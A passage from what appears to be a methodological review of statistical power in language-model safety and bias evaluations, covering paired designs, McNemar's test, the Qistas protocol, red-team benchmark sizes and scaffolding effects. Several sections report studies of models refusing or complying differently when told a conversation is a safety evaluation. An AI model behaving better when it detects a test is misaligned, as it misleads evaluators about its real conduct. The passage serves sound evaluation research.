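Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by about three quarters and the number of answers by about half. Repetition reduces the number of prompts by at most 20% without pairing and 38% with it. It helps more in the paired design because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts, so the model's randomness is a larger share of what remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between prompts "data noise" and the model's randomness "prediction noise".

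Pairing reduces sample sizes by a similar factor in real evaluations. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the required number of prompts per arm by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39), compared with 1.9 (196/102) in the table. Kotawala also warns against multiplying a standard calculator's per-arm sample size by one minus the correlation. With this shortcut, three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked give about 515 prompts for a comparison that needs 1,028.

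Repeated runs help more when a model changes its answer more often. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, and repetition would help more at a higher temperature.

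Refusals are also fairly stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of the prompts received different labels across five runs, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, the range was 5% to 12%, and some of those changes came from the model that did the labelling. Larsen concludes that a single answer is a poor guide to how a model treats a particular prompt. Repeating prompts may still add little to the estimate of an average rate, because most prompts received the same label every time.

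Repeating prompts makes more sense when new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs, which rises with the cost of a new prompt relative to another answer. In the paired example above, if writing and translating a prompt costs as much as 100 answers, five or six answers per condition is best.

### Moderators that can vary on the same prompt

The saving for an interaction depends on the moderator. An evaluator can present one request in several answer formats or translate it into several languages. Each prompt then supplies its own estimate of the interaction, a paired difference of differences:

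D = (with instruction − without, in the low-resource language) − (with instruction − without, in English).

The standard error of the interaction is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. Harm category, however, is a fixed property of the prompt, so the same request cannot be tested as both a weapons request and a fraud request. The evaluator can still pair the answers with and without the instruction, but the average effects in the two categories come from different prompts, so their variances add.

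Suppose the instruction lowers the harmful rate from 20% to 10% in one group and does nothing in the other, with the same correlation of 0.5 as before and one answer per prompt in each condition. If the groups are harm categories, 80% power requires 228 prompts in each, or 456 in total. If they are languages and every prompt appears in both, 228 prompts are enough, but each needs four answers instead of two. The total therefore stays at 912 answers unless the instruction's effects in the two languages are correlated across prompts. If that correlation is 0.3, 160 prompts and 640 answers would be enough.

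*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) contains both kinds of moderator. The study ran identical prompts in six languages, with short notes stating, for example, that the conversation was a safety evaluation. Compared with a note describing ordinary deployment, the effect of the explicit evaluation note was +13.8 on harmful prompts and +3.9 on benign ones. Languages can be compared within each prompt, but comparing +13.8 with +3.9 means comparing two different sets of prompts.

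Translating prompts makes the evaluation less realistic. The results apply to translated prompts, and native speakers may phrase their requests differently or ask for different things. Translation may also change how difficult or explicit a request is, and the effect of that change would appear in the analysis as an effect of the language.

The comparison also determines whether reusing prompts widens or narrows an interval. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers by having four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. For comparisons between different sets of prompts, correlation between answers to the same prompt made the 2,400 answers equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Comparisons between models were more precise because all four models answered the same prompts. Applying the usual correction for correlation to those comparisons would have widened intervals that should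 be narrower.

The analysis preserves this gain only if it keeps each prompt's answers together. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) collected eight answers from each of four models to each of 200 prompts. They estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with every model's answers attached. Resampling each model's answers separately would have discarded the covariance and lost the benefit of pairing.

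### McNemar's test and discordant pairs

Suppose an evaluator sends a model pairs of requests that differ only in which group they mention, and records whether the model refuses each request. The standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes like these is McNemar's. A pair is *concordant* if both requests have the same outcome and *discordant* otherwise. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the request about group A, and c the number in which it refuses only the one about group B. If the model treats the groups alike, each discordant pair is equally likely to count toward b or c. The exact test calculates the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed b and c.

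The p-value does not depend on concordant pairs, in which the model refuses both requests or answers both, because they do not show which group the model treats worse. A split of 12 to 3 has a p-value of 0.035 whether the 15 discordant pairs come from 50 pairs or 5,000. Concordant pairs do affect the estimated gap in refusal rates, which is 18 percentage points with 50 pairs and 0.18 points with 5,000.

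An evaluation with five discordant pairs cannot produce a significant result at the 5% threshold, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.0625. With six pairs, only a split of 6 to 0 is significant.

For larger samples, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(ψ/n), where ψ is the share of discordant pairs. In an example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), 35 of 200 pairs are discordant, so the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points. Two evaluations with the same number of pairs can therefore have very different power. A small ψ makes smaller differences detectable, but the gap between two refusal rates cannot exceed ψ.

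### What Qistas tests and what it only describes

*Qistas* is an Arabic word for a just balance. Alseelawi and Aljumaily designed the protocol for use in any country and wrote its first version for Iraq. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan publicly in October 2026, before running any model, so there are no results yet. The protocol has four kinds of test, which they call axes:

- *Asymmetry* compares the quality of the texts a model writes when only the group in the request changes.
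- *Differential refusal* compares whether a model answers two legitimate requests that differ only in the group.
- *Stereotype reliance* uses questions without enough information to answer. One asks which of two students, from Karbala and Dhi Qar, submitted a file late. The only justified answer is that the text does not say.
- *Framing* records which neutral or loaded terms a model chooses when it describes a documented event.

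The table gives the planned sizes and the smallest effects detectable with 80% power on each axis. Asymmetry effects are in standard deviations of the paired differences.

| Axis | Planned size | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry, all domains | 100 pairs | 0.28, or 0.32 after adjusting for templates |
| Asymmetry, one domain | 40 pairs | 0.45, or 0.52 after adjusting for templates |
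| Stereotype reliance | 60 questions | 66% to 72% of committed answers follow the stereotype |
| Differential refusal | 50 pairs | A split of 84:16 among 15 discordant pairs |
| Framing | 40–50 items | No test |

A committed answer is one in which the model names a person. The stereotype test measures the share of these answers that follow the stereotype and compares it with 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two people. If the test used one in three instead, the rate for random choice among all three options, a model that always guessed between the two people would appear to rely on stereotypes. The test can use only committed answers, which makes the sample smaller. If a model names a person in only 20 of the 60 questions, the smallest share the test can detect rises to 80%.

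A template is a fixed wording used with different groups, and results from the same template tend to resemble each other. To adjust for this, Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume two pairs per template and a correlation of 0.3 between them. The correction used earlier for repeated answers gives 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.3, so 100 pairs carry as much information as 77 independent ones. The refusal figures are not adjusted this way. If the 50 refusal pairs also came two to a template with the same correlation, they would carry as much information as about 38 independent pairs, and the 15 discordant pairs as much as about 12. The detectable split would then be about 87:13.

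The protocol allows hypothesis tests only on whole axes, with all social domains pooled. Results for a single domain, such as region or religious community, appear only as estimates with confidence intervals. If a slice has fewer than 25 pairs, the analysis software also labels it "insufficient sample". Because the rule is in the software, researchers cannot quietly drop it when a small slice produces a striking result. Any report of no evidence for an effect must state the smallest effect the design could have detected.

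*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of privacy leaks by AI agents, follows a similar rule. It tests differences over all 117 cases, but describes the results for the three types of failure, with 75, 24 and 18 cases, without testing them.

An interval from a small slice can still mislead. With 25 pairs, 30% of them discordant, a 95% interval extends about 21 points either side of the estimate. A reader who looks through many such intervals for one that excludes zero is running the tests the protocol rules out. The usual formula can also make the interval too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual error bars often greatly understate the uncertainty in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. Qistas uses other methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole templates.

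One of the four registered hypotheses predicts an interaction, in which the gap in refusals between groups is larger in Iraqi Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The protocol calls for writing 40% to 50% of the templates in both varieties. For each of these templates, the analysis subtracts the gap in one variety from the gap in the other, which gives a paired difference of differences.

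The published table of detectable effects does not include this test. Suppose 30 templates have versions for both groups in both varieties, 30% of pairs are discordant in each variety, and the two gaps are uncorrelated. The planned one-sided test would then have 80% power only for interactions of about 35 points or more. A significant result would be likely only if a model treated the groups very differently in one variety and almost equally in the other.

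The authors also found that their first set of items could not have tested this interaction. Five of the 25 template groups counted as having Iraqi Arabic versions, but those versions were bracketed placeholders. The authors have since written real versions for 30 groups.

### Why the refusal axis grew from 30 to 50 pairs

Alseelawi and Aljumaily first planned 30 pairs for differential refusal and assumed that 30% of them, or nine, would be discordant. With nine discordant pairs, the test reaches 80% power only if 91% of them fall on the same side. It would have reliably detected only a model that, when it treated the two groups differently, almost always refused the same one. The researchers raised the number to 50 pairs because they considered this axis the closest to the finding that led to the protocol, which was that a family of models had refused harmless questions about Iraqi dialect.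 With 15 discordant pairs, the detectable split falls to 84:16.

An 84:16 split among 15 of 50 pairs is a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups' refusal rates. The earlier plan could detect a gap of about 25 points.

Fifty pairs are still too few to detect a more moderate bias. If the model is three times as likely to refuse only group A as to refuse only group B, the discordant pairs split 75:25. Detecting this takes about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the 50. With the expected 15 discordant pairs, the power is about 46%, up from 30% under the earlier plan. For a ratio of two to one, the power is about 21%.

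The assumed 30% discordance may also be too high. The authors accept a refusal pair only if a well-behaved model would clearly answer the request. If a model refuses 5% of the requests about each group, at most 10% of the pairs can be discordant, which is about five pairs and too few for any split to reach significance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a staged search for biases that models do not mention, found discordance of 5% to 20%.

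The correction for multiple tests reduces power further. The detectable effects assume a 5% threshold for each test, but the protocol calls for evaluating 10 to 12 models and applying Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests. With 12 tests and 15 discordant pairs, a single biased model would need a split of at least 14 to 1 for a significant result. If its true split is 84:16, the power falls from about 80% to about 28%. A hypothesis also counts as supported for a model only if the test is significant in two complete runs. These rules protect against false alarms, but the axis could then miss even quite severe bias in one model.

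Adding pairs is slow because the protocol forbids translating items from elsewhere, and reviewers check every item by hand. The latest version has only 16 refusal pairs, of which about five would be discordant at a 30% discordance rate. The authors don't plan to run the test until the set reaches its planned size.

### What 120 prompts per stratum could detect

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) outlines a planned paired study to test whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the task as part of a safety evaluation. Each task appears with three introductions, or frames, which present it as an evaluation, a live user interaction or a standalone request. Each also appears in two paraphrases, with seven answers to every version. The full plan has 480 tasks, 120 in each of four strata: harmful requests, attempts to bypass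 a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), ambiguous requests and harmless ones. Burnat and Davidson have so far run a pilot with 20 tasks.

The planned 480 tasks are meant to give 80% power to detect a 10-point effect of the frame. In the pilot, one model, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused 4.3 points more often under the evaluation frame than under the live-use frame, and 20.7% of the matched pairs of answers were discordant. At that rate of discordance, about 160 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. The authors acknowledge that detecting a 4.3-point effect would take 884 pairs, more than they plan to collect.

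The forecasts count matched pairs of answers, while the plan counts tasks, and the two numbers are equal only if each task supplies one pair. The full study would collect 14 answers to each task under each frame, so it should do somewhat better than forecast. But 14 pairs from one task give less information than 14 independent pairs. In the pilot, 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful answers came from a single task.

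The next table is calculated from the planned sizes, assuming 20% discordance in every stratum. The last column also assumes that half of the variance in the paired differences comes from the randomness of single answers, which averaging over 14 answers would reduce.

| Comparison | Tasks | Minimum detectable effect, one answer per frame | With 14 answers per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the frame | 480 | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |
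| Effect within one stratum | 120 | 11.4 points | 8.4 points |
| One stratum against the other three | 120 and 360 | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |
| One stratum against another | 120 and 120 | 16.2 points | 11.8 points |

A fairly large effect within a stratum of 120 could therefore be detected. But a difference in effect between two strata, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, could be detected only if it were nearly three times as large as the smallest detectable average effect. If the effect were 10 points among harmful requests and 5 among jailbreaks, the comparison would probably miss the difference. Models also rarely refuse harmless requests under any frame, so a small effect in the harmless stratum might mean only that there were few refusals to change.

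Models can be compared on the same tasks, and the pilot found some large differences between them with only 20 tasks. Compared with the live-use frame, the evaluation frame raised refusals by 4.3 points in OLMo-3-Instruct and lowered them by 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B. This effect differed significantly between OLMo-3-Instruct and each of the other four instruction-tuned models. These findings apply only to the models tested.

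The differences in harmful answers depended on which model did the labelling. With the original judge, three of the four models differed significantly from OLMo-3-Instruct in how the frame affected harmful compliance. When Burnat and Davidson relabelled the same answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly. The two judges applied different criteria for harm, and adding more tasks or answers would not resolve that difference.

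## Eight red-team benchmarks and rare harms

Most of the examples so far started from a harm rate of 20%. Safety-trained models often have a much lower harm rate on plain requests, and a change in a rare outcome is much harder to measure. Kaur audited eight public safety test suites for language models. Several are collections of prompts for *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. Kaur checked whether each suite is large enough to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

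### Power to detect a halving from 1%

Kaur simulates two models answering a suite of n prompts, one with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% and the other with a rate of 0.5%, and treats each prompt as an independent trial. A one-sided test at the 5% threshold compares the two proportions of harmful answers. Power is the share of 8,000 repetitions in which the result is significant.

The table shows four of the eight suites, including those with the lowest and highest power. The last column uses a normal approximation for the two-sided test from the earlier examples.

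| Suite | Prompts | Expected harmful answers, at 1% and at 0.5% | Power, one-sided (Kaur) | Power, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.3 | 14.9% | 10% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% | 47% |

The two extremes are XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Neither suite measures harmful answers, but Kaur puts them on the same scale as the other six because developers cite all eight to support claims that a model is safe to deploy.

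The number of prompts needed for 80% power follows from the same formula as before. The multiplier of 2.8 is 2.8016 before rounding, so for a two-sided test

n = 2.8016² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 4,670 per arm.

A one-sided test replaces 2.8016 with 2.486 and needs 3,679 prompts. For a halving from any starting rate p, the two-sided formula simplifies to n = 7.85 × (6/p − 5). When harm is rare, a starting rate ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many prompts.

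Even the low figures in the table are too high for the smaller suites. With 400 prompts per arm, the evaluator expects four harmful answers from one model and two from the other. Under Fisher's exact test, a difference is significant only if one model gives at least six harmful answers and the other gives none, or the split is similarly lopsided. The two-sided power is then about 4.5%, less than the 5% false-positive rate the threshold allows.

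Kaur's simulation doesn't account for pairing, which reduces the number of prompts needed. If both models answer the same prompts and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 2,470 prompts are enough. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails. All the discordant pairs then favor the safer model, and the evaluator needs at least six of them. Getting six with 80% probability still takes about 1,600 prompts, three times the size of AdvBench.

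### Detecting a difference between two harm categories

Suppose a safety measure halves the harm rate in one category, from 1% to 0.5%, and does nothing in another, where the rate stays at 1%. The interaction is half a percentage point, and the variances of the four cells add as before:

n = 2.8016² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 + 2 × 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 10,900 per cell.

That is about 43,500 prompts in total, compared with 9,340 to show that the measure works in one category. If the measure has half its effect in the second category, lowering the rate there to 0.75%, each cell needs about 40,500 prompts.

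The next table gives the requirement for other starting rates, again with 80% power, a two-sided test and separate prompts in each cell.

| Harm rate without the measure | Prompts per arm to detect a halving | Prompts per cell to show a halving in one category and no effect in another |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 450 |
| 10% | 430 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4,670 | 10,900 |
| 0.1% | 47,100 | 109,800 |

No suite in the audit is close to the sample sizes required in the lower rows. At a starting rate of 8%, which Kaur uses for frequent kinds of harm, half of the suites have enough power to detect a drop to 4% when each suite is analyzed as a whole.

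### What is left after dividing a benchmark by category

*HarmBench* (2024) contains 400 text prompts in seven categories of harm, an average of 57 per category. The paper reports that attacks succeed about equally often in every category on average, but that success rates against individual models vary substantially between categories. Evaluators searching for resistant subgroups look for this variation within models. The researchers tried 18 attack methods on 33 models, but using more attacks on the same prompts leaves the average number of distinct requests per category at 57.

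*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of such a division. It reports results for several set-ups of the model Mistral-Large on 300 HarmBench prompts, excluding the copyright category. The table compares the set-ups labelled "Helpful" and "SA". The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives the lowest starting rate at which a test in that category would have 80% power to detect a halving of that rate.

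| Category | Prompts | Harmful requests answered, Helpful and SA | Starting rate needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 15 and 2 | 49% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 29 and 24 | 44% |
| Harassment | 25 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| Other harmful content | 22 | 5 and 0 | 77% |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 8 and 7 | 45% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 47 and 29 | 45% |
| All | 300 | 105 and 62 | 14% |

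Misinformation is the only category in which the Helpful set-up answered often enough for a test to reliably detect a halving of that rate. If the starting rate were 1%, most of these categories would probably contain no harmful answers, with or without a safety measure.

Illegal activities may well be a resistant category for the SA set-up, but 65 prompts are too few to settle it. The count falls only from eight to seven, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.78 for that comparison. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of 12.5 percentage points to a rise of 9.4, which easily includes a halving from 12.3%. Comparing this category with the other five together gives an interaction of 16 points and a p-value of about 0.02. With six categories to choose from, a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.008. The interaction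 test here treats the two set-ups' answers as independent, as the paper's own tests do, and pairing them by prompt might give a clearer result.

### What zero harmful answers can establish

Comparing two models is harder than showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit. Kaur stresses this distinction because a suite can be far too small for the comparison and still large enough to set a useful limit.

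If a model's true harm rate is p, the chance of no harmful answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 299 prompts, this is just under 5%, so an evaluator who sees no harmful answers can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Comparing a rate of 1% with one of 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per arm. When none of n answers is harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The approximation is called the "rule of three", and the exact limit is the zero-event case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

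| Prompts, all answered harmlessly | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | 80% |
| 65 | 4.5% | 52% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 2% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | Almost zero |

If none of the 400 HarmBench prompts produced a harmful response, the upper 95% confidence limit on the average harm rate would be 0.75%. For a category with 22 prompts, the limit would be 12.7%. It would rise to about 20% if the limits for all seven categories had to hold at once with 95% confidence.

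A test that finds no harmful outputs also gives a lower confidence limit of zero for the rate of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of the Clopper–Pearson interval, because proving that a rare harm exists can take an enormous number of samples.

A model has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. With 299 prompts, a model whose true rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers. For an 80% chance, its rate must be below about 0.075%, or one harmful answer in 1,340. An evaluator who allows no harmful answers will therefore fail many models that meet the 1% standard. A larger test that allows a few harmful answers can avoid this.

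Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs by dividing the result's probability at an acceptable harm rate by its probability at twice that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. With 65 prompts, it is only 1.4 times as likely, so someone who gave the higher rate a 50% chance should lower that to 42%. Kaur writes that a laboratory running AdvBench on a category with a 1% harm rate may claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards safety. This claim holds only if all 520 prompts belong to the category.

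A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, because either rate would probably produce none. With 520 prompts and a lower rate that is half the higher one, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result if the higher rate is below about 0.13%. If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, a single harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce more than one on average.

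Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks are not a practical way to test for the rarest harms. Suppose a regulator considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The regulator then needs 915 clean answers when the higher rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for even rarer harms.

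### Independent prompts and assumed harm rates

All these figures depend on the prompts being independent, but benchmarks often contain families of prompts that are versions of the same request. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per family with a correlation of 0.1 leave only 29% of the information that independent prompts would give. Clustering also makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, because harmful answers tend to occur together in a few families.

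Kaur warns against simply putting the reduced sample size into the exact interval and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family of prompts has its own harm rate. For 520 prompts with the clustering in this example, that model raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.57% to about 1.2% when no harms are observed.

Kaur acknowledges that the 1% harm rate is an assumption, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. The exact power percentages depend on it, but the broader conclusion holds over a wide range of assumptions. Current suites can provide useful evidence about harms with rates near 1% but very little about harms with rates near 0.01%.

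The suites may also not represent the prompts a deployed model receives. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Without further assumptions, a low harm rate on the benchmarks therefore does not put an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use. Since the queries came mostly from ordinary users, the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, which they are meant to imitate.

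### Raising the elicitation rate

An evaluator can reduce these sample sizes by making harmful answers more common during the test. If a stronger attack raises the harm rate from 1% to 20% when the safety measure is absent, and the measure still halves the rate, the evaluator needs 196 prompts per arm instead of 4,670. Showing that the measure works in one category and not in another takes about 450 prompts per cell instead of 10,900. But the results then apply to that attack, and the measure may affect plain requests differently from requests designed to get around it.

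A high success rate is not enough to make an attack informative about whether a model is safe. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to be unsafe, and laboratories almost never report one. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual, a failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests.

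*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request. It uses the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, another of the suites in Kaur's audit. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were labelled harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests had at least one answer labelled harmful. Some of these labels may be errors. If a judge mislabelled one safe answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of the requests would have at least one answer labelled harmful even if every answer were safe.

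Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*:

1. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often.
2. They sample answers from the unsafe version and label each one as harmful or harmless.
3. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the samples.

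The weighting corrects for the unsafe version producing harmful answers too often. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators cannot use it on a model they can only query.

The method gives more information about each request, but an evaluator who wants to compare harm categories still needs many requests in each one. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's harm probability by several orders of magnitude. More precise estimates for each request would also help that comparison when harm is rare, because most single answers then give little information about a request.

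### How often published evaluations lack power

Low power was common before current language models. In 2020, Card and colleagues examined claimed improvements on GLUE, a then-standard set of language-understanding tests, and estimated that only 46% of the claims came from comparisons with adequate power. On one test with 1,725 items, the smallest reliably detectable improvement was 1.62 percentage points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points. Studies that used human ratings had similar problems, as the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, could usually detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

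Many later papers do not report enough for readers to assess the uncertainty of their results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that researchers rarely used statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts the share that used tests or estimates of uncertainty at 16%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple testing.

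Other studies test one prompt at a time with only a few repeated answers. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) re-examined studies that counted the brands language models recommend, several of which asked each question five times. For one model and one prompt under two conditions, five answers per condition gave 15% to 19% power to detect a large difference. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 answers. In a simulation that pooled eight prompts and three models, however, five answers gave 97% power to detect a medium-sized difference. A study with enough repetition to compare averages over prompts can therefore still have far too little to support a claim about a single prompt.

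These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which withdrew earlier results based partly on synthetic data. All the studies come from Żatuchin's research group, which is affiliated with a company that sells the method. The power figures come from simulations, so they do not depend on the studies' findings, but nobody has shown that they apply to refusals or harmful answers.

The clinical audit *KAISEN* shows the same problem outside language models. None of its 78 groups of synthetic patients reached the roughly 8,000 patients required. Only patients who have the disease count toward the gap in missed cases, so the useful samples were even smaller, with about nine patients in the smallest racial group. The average gap between age groups was 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the smallest detectable gap was about 0.33, so *KAISEN* rightly does not conclude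 that age made no difference. Its estimates of the smallest detectable gaps may be too high, though. By those estimates, 12 of the 15 ways of dividing patients lacked the power to detect the observed gaps, yet ten of those 12 gave significant results for most diseases.

At least one review found that most of the evaluations it could assess were large enough. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that compressing a model, which makes it cheaper to run, leaves its accuracy essentially unchanged. None had a margin set in advance, and five included too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten used enough test items to support equivalence within 2 percentage points, and the eleventh was borderline. Testing the compressed model and its original on the same items helps because they agree on most of them. If the models disagree on a share ψ of items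 and their true accuracies are equal, an equivalence test with a margin of m needs about 6.18 × ψ/m² items for 80% power. With 14% disagreement, typical for the general-knowledge test MMLU, a 2-point margin needs about 2,160 items.

A margin of 2 percentage points would be useless for a rare harm because it would allow a 1% harm rate to triple. With a margin of 0.25 points and disagreement on 1% of prompts, Singh's formula requires about 9,900 prompts in each category where an evaluator wants to claim that compression has not changed the harm rate.

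## Six models under four deployment set-ups

Most benchmarks are too small to compare the effects of a safety measure in two groups, but some interactions are large enough to detect with a few hundred questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found several while testing how the software around a language model changes its scores on safety benchmarks.

This software is called a *scaffold*. It can split a task into steps, give the model tools, return an answer for review or combine several answers. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues describe scaffolds as programs that turn a model into an agent, and argue that the choice of scaffold can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. Developers usually run safety benchmarks without a scaffold, so the published scores may not apply to the products people use.

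### The design and what it could detect

Gringras tested six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2) in four set-ups:

- *Direct*: the model receives a question and answers it.
- *ReAct*: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
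- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers. Only the splitting and combining steps receive the original question.

The four benchmarks contain 2,617 questions in total. BBQ has 800 questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA has 817 about common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 500 requests, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125. The last 500 are opinion questions that test sycophancy. A user describes their own views, and the answer counts as safe if it does not simply match them.

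Testing every model on every question in every set-up gives 62,808 answers in total, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. The largest exclusion was all 2,000 of Gemini's answers on sycophancy, which were dropped because they came from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sycophancy results therefore cover five of the six models.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The registered analyses included two interaction tests, one for whether the scaffolds' effects differ between models and one for whether they differ between benchmarks.

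The power calculation assumed 500 questions in each condition and safe answers to 90% of them. One model's score on one benchmark would then have to fall by about 5.8 points for the study to have 80% power to detect the change. This calculation does not cover differences between models. On sycophancy, the models gave safe answers only 34% of the time in the direct set-up, and answers vary more at that rate. Comparing the effect of a scaffold on two models involves four cells of 500 answers. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

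√(4 × 0.34 × 0.66 / 500) = 4.2 points,

and the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times as large, or about 12 points. A change in one model has to be about 8.4 points.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they treat the answers as independent, although the models answered the same questions in every set-up. In Gringras's counts for sycophancy, 27% of answers changed between safe and unsafe when the set-up changed from direct to map-reduce. If the answers had been independent, about 44% would be expected to change. Accounting for this pairing lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 12 points to about 9.

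### Testing many interactions at once

Six models and four set-ups give (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 15 interaction terms. Fifteen independent tests at the 5% threshold would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Gringras instead used a Wald test, which combines all the terms into one statistic. If the scaffolds affected every model equally, this statistic would average about 15 and exceed 25 in 5% of studies.

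| Do the scaffolds' effects differ between | Interaction terms | 5% threshold | Wald statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 25.0 | 493.2 |
| Models, leaving out Opus 4.6 | 12 | 21.0 | 314.9 |
| Benchmarks | 9 | 16.9 | 938.0 |
| Models, on sycophancy only | 12 | 21.0 | 183.9 |

None of the four results could plausibly be due to chance. With smaller effects, the choice of test would have mattered more. A combined test covers every possible pattern of differences, so it is inefficient when only one difference exists. If a single model responded differently to a single scaffold, the combined test would need about 2.4 times as much data as a test of that difference alone. A Bonferroni-corrected set of 15 tests that included that difference would need about 1.8 times as much. The combined test does better when several models differ moderately.

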